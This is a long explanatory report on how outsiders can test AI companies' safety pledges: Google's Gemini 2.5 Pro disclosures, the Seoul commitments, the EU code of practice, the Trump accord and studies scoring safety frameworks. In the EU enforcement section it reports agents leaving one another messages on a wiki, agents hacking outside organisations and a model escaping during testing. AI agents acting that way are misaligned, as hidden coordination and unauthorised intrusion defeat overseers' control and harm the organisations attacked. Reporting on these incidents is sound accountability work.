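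The following March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, without a system card.

### What the companies promised

The text, as archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the White House list and adds eight numbered commitments. Four passages bear on what Google did:

- In the general list, companies promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities", along with limitations and suitable uses.
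- Under commitment I, they assess risks "before deploying that model or system" and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or "their home governments".
- Under commitment VII, they are open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, unless that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. They share what they can't publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".
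- Under commitment VIII, they "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's is the United States government, although Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, is based in London.

The only deadline in the Seoul commitments was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The commitments give no date for reports on individual models and don't specify when sharing is "appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses one of the questions they leave open.

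### From the release to the letter

On 25 March 2025, Google made an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety testing. Within days it extended the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April, Google DeepMind told *Fortune* that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether the AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had also tested the model.

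On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch.

On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the release with the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023 and the Seoul commitments.

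On 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published a model card. *Fortune* counted six pages and *TIME* eight. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family".

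On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a 17-page document that included results from specific tests. The document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report appeared in late June.

On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, in an open letter that *TIME* saw first. The British branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, organised the letter. Answering a question *Fortune* had asked in April, Google told *TIME* that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute, but only after the release on 25 March. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

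### "Experimental"

Doshi said an experimental release was meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch. The Seoul text makes no exception for experiments, but it doesn't define "deploying" either, so Google could argue that a trial is not yet a deployment. That reading would be fair for a trial with a few hundred volunteers, but it is very hard to apply to a model that was already open to hundreds of millions of people.

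Google's other defence was that the reports were coming. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for them, and a delay of a few weeks is defensible, because a launch-day deadline could push staff to rush their tests. But Google said it had tested the model before release. If those tests were complete, it could have published at least a summary at launch. If important ones were unfinished, its assurances in early April gave the wrong impression. Bankston suspected that testing was unfinished, but he also thought Google might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model's full release. Doshi's account fits the second explanation better.

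For nearly five weeks, outsiders had no test results from which to judge how close Gemini 2.5 Pro was to the level of help with cyberattacks that Google considers dangerous. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model had reached an alert threshold, which Google sets below that level to get early warning. Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

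### Three complaints and the wording of the pledge

Critics often conflated three complaints that the text of the Seoul commitments treats quite differently: that Google published late, that it would not say whether governments had tested the model, and that the British institute had no access before the release.

| Complaint | What happened | Relevant wording | Does the text forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
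| Late publication | A short card after 22 days and detailed results after 34 | "Publicly report", with no deadline | Not explicitly |
| Silence about government testing | No public answer from early April to late August | Explain how governments take part, "if at all" | Yes, on the most natural reading |
| No access for the British institute before release | The institute received the model after 25 March | Consider outside results "as appropriate" | No |

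Most people who heard that Google had promised to report on its models would have expected a report when the model came out, since that is when they start using it. The delay went against that expectation, even if it didn't break the wording of the promise. The parliamentarians nevertheless put the delay first. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes their letter, in which they call the delay a "failure to honour" the commitment.

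Google's silence about whether it had shown the model to any government is harder to defend. Commitment VIII includes the words "if at all", so a company that has shown its model to no government still has to say so. Google could reply that the commitment requires only a general account of how it works with outsiders, or that this promise has no deadline either. But reporters had asked about a particular model, and Google took almost five months to answer. *Fortune* wrote in April that Google was "potentially" in violation of commitment VIII. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the evidence file behind the letter, calls that violation explicit, but says only that Google broke the "spirit" of commitment I.

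The lack of early access may be the most serious of the three for safety, because the institute cannot get a problem fixed before launch if it receives the model afterwards. But commitment I mentions home governments only as an example of whose results a company might consider, and Britain isn't Google's home government. The expectation of early access came partly from the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, where four major developers agreed to let governments test models before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not given the British institute that access. Google had also let the institute evaluate earlier Gemini models, so people had some reason to expect it to do so again.

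Google's public statement in August, a response to a complaint about transparency, encouraged that assumption. Google said that its models underwent safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". *Fortune* printed this without mentioning that the institute got the model after the release. Its readers could easily have concluded that a government had checked Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public used it, which is a clear substance gap.

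*Fortune* had also asked about the American institute, which matters more under the Seoul text because the United States is Google's home government. The answer *TIME* published covers only the British institute.

### Who did the checking

Reporters did most of the original work. They noticed that the model card was missing, compared the release with Google's pledge and asked specific questions. PauseAI then compiled a timeline of the published facts, with links to archived copies of the card from before and after the update, so readers could see what Google had added. PauseAI is not a neutral source, and its document ends with a section on unemployment and human extinction, but its main dates match those in the press.

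The parliamentarians' letter added more authority than evidence. Its signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The letter may also have helped persuade Google to give *TIME* information in August that it had not given *Fortune* in April. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name each outside tester along with the dates of its tests. The Seoul text would have been much easier to enforce if it had included these requirements.

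None of these people had inside information or legal powers. Someone at the AI Security Institute must have known when the model arrived, but the public learned the date from Google, through a magazine. In July, the minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament how the government would make the signatories keep their word. She replied that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

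The press checked the pledge itself less carefully. *TIME* and *Fortune* wrote in August that the summit took place in February 2024, although *Fortune* had correctly given May in its first article. The error doesn't affect the substance of the criticism, but a company under criticism could have used it to cast doubt on the rest of the reporting.

Commitment VIII was useful to reporters because they could easily show a breach by asking a yes-or-no question and reporting that Google had not answered. Google still faced few consequences for going back on the promise beyond some bad publicity.

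### Other companies that signed

PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told *TIME* that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby, but was also worried about other apparent violations. In the audit of the White House pledges, which covered the period to December 2024, Google had ranked third-best of sixteen companies.

OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing it in February 2025, the same delay as for Google's first card. It declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI could argue that they did not cover GPT-4.1. Google could not argue this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had advertised the model as the leader. However, OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published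 safety results. Without a new report, nobody outside the company could tell whether the more capable model was also more dangerous.

Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one and drew similar criticism. *TIME* reported at the end of August that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. xAI's safety reporting later improved. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

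The deadline for safety frameworks was much easier to check, because a company either had published one by the French summit or had not. Google met it. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, and the second to 4 February 2025. xAI had only a draft in time for the summit, and then missed its own target of May 2025 for the final version. Mistral AI, the French signatory, had not published a framework when the summit opened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does include frameworks from NVIDIA and Magic, which were not among the original sixteen signatories. Reporters could tell from a missing framework that a company had not kept this promise, but they could tell little about a framework's quality from the fact that it existed.

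### How Google documented later models

Google's reports became much longer and more informative. In November 2025, Google set out its risk assessment for Gemini 3 Pro area by area. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests but none of the 13 in a newer set. These results put it above the alert threshold, but Google judged it to be below the dangerous level.

According to the report, outside testers chose their own methods, and Google considered their findings when deciding whether the model had reached a dangerous level. Those who tested for chemical and biological risks found that the model might save time for people with technical training but gave others little help and sometimes made them do worse. They tested an earlier version that Google considered similar enough to the final one.

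This is a far better answer to commitment VIII than the one Google gave in April 2025. But the sections on weapons identify the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader cannot tell how many there were or whether a government was among them. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that known testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of AI products, found that Google mentioned outside raters for the Gemini app without naming them. Confidentiality may explain some of this, but the Gemini 3 Pro report names Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial involving Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google can evidently identify an outside group when it chooses to.

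In 2026 Google launched a powerful model more cautiously. On 30 September it said it would give Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google's post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), followed on 13 October. Some outsiders may therefore have had the model before they could read the report, but a release to vetted experts is much closer to an experiment than Google's March 2025 release was.

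It is hard to say how much of this change the letter caused. Google revised its framework in September 2025, less than a month after the letter, but new laws and more dangerous models also gave it reasons to write more. Google has kept its discretion over when to involve outsiders. Under the version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* current since April 2026, it involves them "where required or appropriate".

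### What governments did

No government appears to have penalised Google or formally found that it had broken the pledge, and the commitments gave no government the power to do so. Peter Kyle, who later became Britain's technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the British government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration.

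In September 2026 the American government made early access for the British institute less likely. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to a *Politico* report cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

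According to the subheading of Kelly's article, Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model, but if *Politico*'s account is right, the company was doing what its own government had asked. It could do so without breaking the Seoul commitments. A reporter who treats early access for the British institute as a sign of a careful company would now first have to find out whether the company was free to give it.

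## Signing the European code of practice and later pledges

The governments that collected promises at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 had no power to penalise a company for breaking them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it is backed by the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. Outsiders might therefore learn more about a company from its signature on the code than from the earlier pledges.

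### The code and the law behind it

The AI Act sets out developers' duties in broad terms. The Commission chose independent experts to write a code explaining how to meet them, and published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, described the code as non-binding guidance. It has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

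- Transparency, which includes a standard form for documenting a model
- Copyright, on how to comply with EU copyright law
- Safety and Security, on managing severe risks from the most advanced models

The first two chapters correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which covers every developer of general-purpose models. The third corresponds to Article 55, which covers only the few whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A small developer's signature is therefore little evidence of how it handles severe risks.

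The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists some that bind all developers, such as keeping technical documentation for the AI Office and having a copyright policy. Signing makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), officials promised signatories less paperwork and said they would focus enforcement on whether signatories followed the code. Companies that refused to sign would have to prove compliance by other means and might face more scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

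### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published on 1 August 2025. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI had called the code a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Before reading the final documents, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said his company would probably sign. This was because it wanted to be supportive and welcomed direct contact with the AI Office, he said in a Reuters report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

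Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created "legal uncertainties" and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that he also agreed with European companies that feared the code would "throttle" AI development in Europe. Mistral AI was among the European companies that had asked for a two-year delay to the Act itself. The Commission turned them down, and Mistral is now listed as a signatory, so a signature doesn't show that a company likes the rules.

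Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but must show compliance some other way. xAI promised as much as OpenAI did on severe risks. Much of the documentation the Act requires goes to the AI Office rather than the public, so signing does not necessarily show that a company is open.

The press mostly reported the list of signatories as a division between companies that cooperated with Brussels and one that did not. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) opened by naming xAI alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as signatories and said Meta had declined. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If that accusation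 was fair, the signatures are even weaker evidence of what the companies wanted.

The list has also changed. By August 2026 it had 21 full signatories plus xAI. An earlier version began with Accexible, a company that no longer appears. The list shows only current signatories, so a reporter has to compare dated copies to notice that a company has gone.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

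The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but it must wait until 2027 to use them on models that were already on the market when the rules took effect, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

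Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These are much better questions than whether a company has a safety team or has signed a pledge. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that companies can be fined for repeatedly failing to answer or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers.

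Nothing published so far shows that the AI Office has treated signatories differently from companies that refused to sign. Virkkunen said the office had not sent the safety questions to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. She did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they were among them. Signing may help a company join that dialogue, since signatories have their own taskforce, chaired by the office. On copyright, the office wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions, and either group could easily include signatories.

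In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office now expects developers either to have signed the code or to be following its three chapters in another way. His firm represents developers before the office, so he has seen the process from their side. If he is right, Meta's refusal to sign has not freed it from much of what the code contains.

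Signing did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from investigation. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz to leave messages for one another. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it in time.

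On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If it doesn't, the code cannot fill the gap, because the fines are for breaches of the Act.

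Borak mentions that a Meta model was also involved in one of the summer's hacking incidents. If Meta faced a harsher response than the two signatories did for a similar incident, that would be the first real evidence that refusing to sign has consequences. But three companies with different incidents are too few to support a conclusion either way.

### President Trump's accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-off agreement. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised "robust internal controls" on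 its models and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A CBS News headline quoted a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution". But the White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also said it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, an odd argument given that the agreement announced that day depends on outside auditors.

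There is a case for the accord. The 2023 pledges had no outside auditor to check compliance, and an independent audit later scored the signatories from 13 to 83 percent. Zuckerberg called the new agreement "a start", and the text says it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

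Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

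House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative solutions in an earlier House report. But five days before the accord, Democratic senators Brian Schatz, who had questioned OpenAI about its computing pledge in 2024, and Mark Warner introduced a bill with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, a year-long violation could cost a company about $91 million.

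The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan, they agreed that by 31 December each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a public timetable for its technical controls. They also agreed that each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board review is softer, and says each company "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

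None of these deadlines covers the completion of an audit or the publication of its results. The accord lets each company hire its own auditor, and a committee of the company's own board reviews the findings. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Desai (2026) asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter standards for auditors, but the question is still a sensible one to ask about this accord.

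### What a company loses by signing and not complying

A company that breaks the Trump accord risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure. It may also face some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims and might do so if a company falsely told the public it had an independent auditor. California's law, covered later, goes further by requiring companies to follow their own published safety frameworks. But a company could hire an auditor, give it a narrow task and keep the report private without clearly breaking the accord.

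The loss from signing the European code is harder to work out. The maximum fine is large, at 3 percent of turnover for a big company, but refusers face the same maximum. The signature therefore matters only if it changes a company's chance of being caught, or the size of the fine it is likely to get. Suppose that a careless company gains *B* in reputation and saved paperwork by signing, at a cost of *c*. Let *p*₀ be its chance of being fined if it refuses and *p*₁ its chance if it signs, and let *L* be the fine. It will sign whenever

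*B* − *c* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L*.

In a hypothetical example, a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million and has a 10 percent chance of paying it if it doesn't sign. If signing raises that chance to 20 percent, because the code is more specific than the Act and breaches are easier to prove, signing costs the company €30 million on average. If signing lowers the chance to 5 percent, because officials trust signatories more, it saves the company €15 million on average. The lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that Bertuzzi described would therefore make the code more attractive to careless companies and make a signature weaker evidence that a company takes safety seriously. The Commission could avoid this by keeping paperwork light for signatories while checking them as thoroughly as other companies.

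Comparing the companies' choices helps a little.

| Company | European code, August 2026 | Trump accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Signed, as part of SpaceX |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Not among the signatories |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Not among the signatories |

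Meta signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Trump accord, none of which carried a penalty, but refused to sign the European code of practice, the only one backed by a law. That suggests Meta thought the code would be a burden. Kaplan's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act is, if correct, the best argument that signing is evidence of seriousness, because signatories would then have accepted obligations they could have avoided. Meta's refusal doesn't show that it is less careful than the companies that signed. It could follow every measure in the safety chapter and still object to the copyright chapter, although xAI's partial signature shows that Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone.

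Outsiders learn most from a signature when it exposes a company to a check or penalty that it would otherwise have escaped. The AI Act includes a procedure that could produce such promises. Cornelißen explains that before ordering a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. If the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic leads to such commitments, they would deserve more weight than either company's signature on the code.

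The accord will be easier to test at first. From 1 January 2027, reporters can ask all six companies who their auditor is, what it may examine, when it will finish, and whether it can publish its findings without the company's approval. A careless company could name an auditor as easily as a careful one, but would find it much harder to give a good answer about publication.

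## What published safety frameworks commit companies to

A company that signs the safety chapter of the European code has to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. The Seoul commitments asked for one too, by a deadline, and California now requires one from large developers. Twelve companies had published a framework by October 2025, while six others that had promised to, including Mistral AI and Inflection, had not. Anyone can quickly check whether a framework exists, but finding out what the twelve documents oblige their companies to do means reading more than 100 pages closely.

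### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, published such a reading in December 2025 and later revised it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted to AI from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths from chemical weapons.

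A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 50 percent if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100 percent if it is exemplary. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best existing provision on every criterion.

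| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How a model could cause harm, including in ways nobody has thought of yet | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which measurements trigger action | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and continued monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
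| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decision, and what the company discloses | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33 percent, followed by G42 of the United Arab Emirates with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere came last with 8 percent. (The first version of the study gave Anthropic 35 percent and the peer ceiling as 52.)

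Low scores against the standards of nuclear power are unsurprising in such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. Falling short of the peer ceiling is more damning, because some company has already put each part of it in writing. A company with the median score could triple that score by adopting commitments its competitors have already made.

Total scores can be misleading, though. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16 percent overall, but xAI scored 5 percent for risk treatment and NVIDIA scored 14. Cohere scored low partly because its framework has a different purpose. METR notes that the framework emphasises risks in particular fields rather than only catastrophes. Cohere still scored highest of the twelve on putting the most severe and likely risks first.

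No company stated both how severe a harm it would tolerate and how likely that harm could be. OpenAI came fairly close by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability. Measurable thresholds were also rare. OpenAI had one for AI that speeds up its own development, defined as a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most companies used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

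### "Will" and "may"

Stelling and colleagues gave firm promises more points than discretionary ones. Google DeepMind has made both kinds about updating safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, the company said the safety case "will be updated" after red-teaming and whenever Google revised its threat models. In version 3.0, from that September, it said safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

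Under the first sentence, a reporter could pick a model and ask whether Google had updated its safety case, when, and after what red-teaming. The sentence gave no deadline, so Google could still have answered "not yet", but that answer would have become less convincing every month. Under the second sentence, Google could leave a safety case untouched for years and keep its word. Even a leaked memo calling for an update wouldn't prove a breach, because "may" makes updates optional. Outsiders therefore have almost no chance of catching the company breaking this promise, and a careless company could make it without giving anything up.

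The easiest promises to check contain a date or a number. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold, so a reporter can ask for the date of the last evaluation. G42 promises an annual external audit of its compliance with its framework, so a reporter can ask each year who conducted the audit.

A firmly worded commitment can still cover very little. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written every required report without judging whether its decisions were sensible.

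Companies need some discretion, because a developer that promises to use a particular test may have to keep using it after somebody invents a better one. A developer could stay free to switch tests and still give outsiders something to check by promising to publish its reasons whenever it departs from its plan.

### Revisions that weakened commitments

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed it to having outsiders red-team its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances. By August, the first commitment was gone and the second had become "we may notify".

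xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, which it had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI may have learned that the thresholds were badly chosen, or it may have removed them because they were inconvenient. It published no explanation that would help an outsider decide.

Google has made some of the wording in its framework less specific. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Still, its framework was the only one of the twelve to cover all four main risk areas that SaferAI looked for.

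Version 3.0 also allowed Google to consider how much risk its model would add beyond the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses. If every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standards could become an excuse for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum reasonably replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carried on regardless.

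SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework before February 2026, when the company rewrote it and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did at least explain the change in detail. None of these revisions proves that a company's internal practice got worse, since a company can simplify its public documents while improving its procedures.

### Who can overrule the executives

Ten of the twelve frameworks explain reasonably well how the company decides whether to release a model, but they explain much less clearly who can object. Only Anthropic had a clearly dedicated executive risk officer, and only OpenAI and Naver scored well for oversight by a board committee. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership, which can decide without the group.

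All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Some companies may promise this in private contracts, but their frameworks give outsiders no reason to expect it.

### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so they may have underrated a company that works carefully but writes little, and overrated one that writes well but doesn't follow through. xAI showed the second problem when it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

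They also scored only whether a commitment was present, so a company could get credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything, or for an audit by somebody unqualified. Scoring involves judgement, but the researchers published their reasoning and the relevant quotations so that readers can disagree with a particular score.

The totals are hard to interpret, as G42's third place shows. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so the result may simply show that risk specialists write more complete documents. G42 is also not among the five leading developers, and companies outside that group scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. These companies may have better ideas, or they may find ambitious promises easier to make because their models are less likely to test those promises.

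### The AI Safety Index

A journalist writing about AI safety on a short deadline is more likely to use a table of grades than 780 scores. The best-known table is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies.

Staff at the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public. The staff also sent the companies 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades for each domain, then averaged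 those results.

| Company | Index score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No framework |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | 16% |
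| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 | F | F | No framework |

The weakest domain was existential safety, where no company got more than a D+.

Letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI had a C+ in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and fell to a C in the 2026 edition because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, though that edition still lists a C+ in one place. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but part of the drop may come from changes in the evidence. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the survey, and the institute had added indicators for major safety incidents and military use.

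Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though the company dropped its pause commitment in the meantime. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers may have given more weight to the new framework's provisions for outside review. The panel also gained a member, and individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell what caused the rise.

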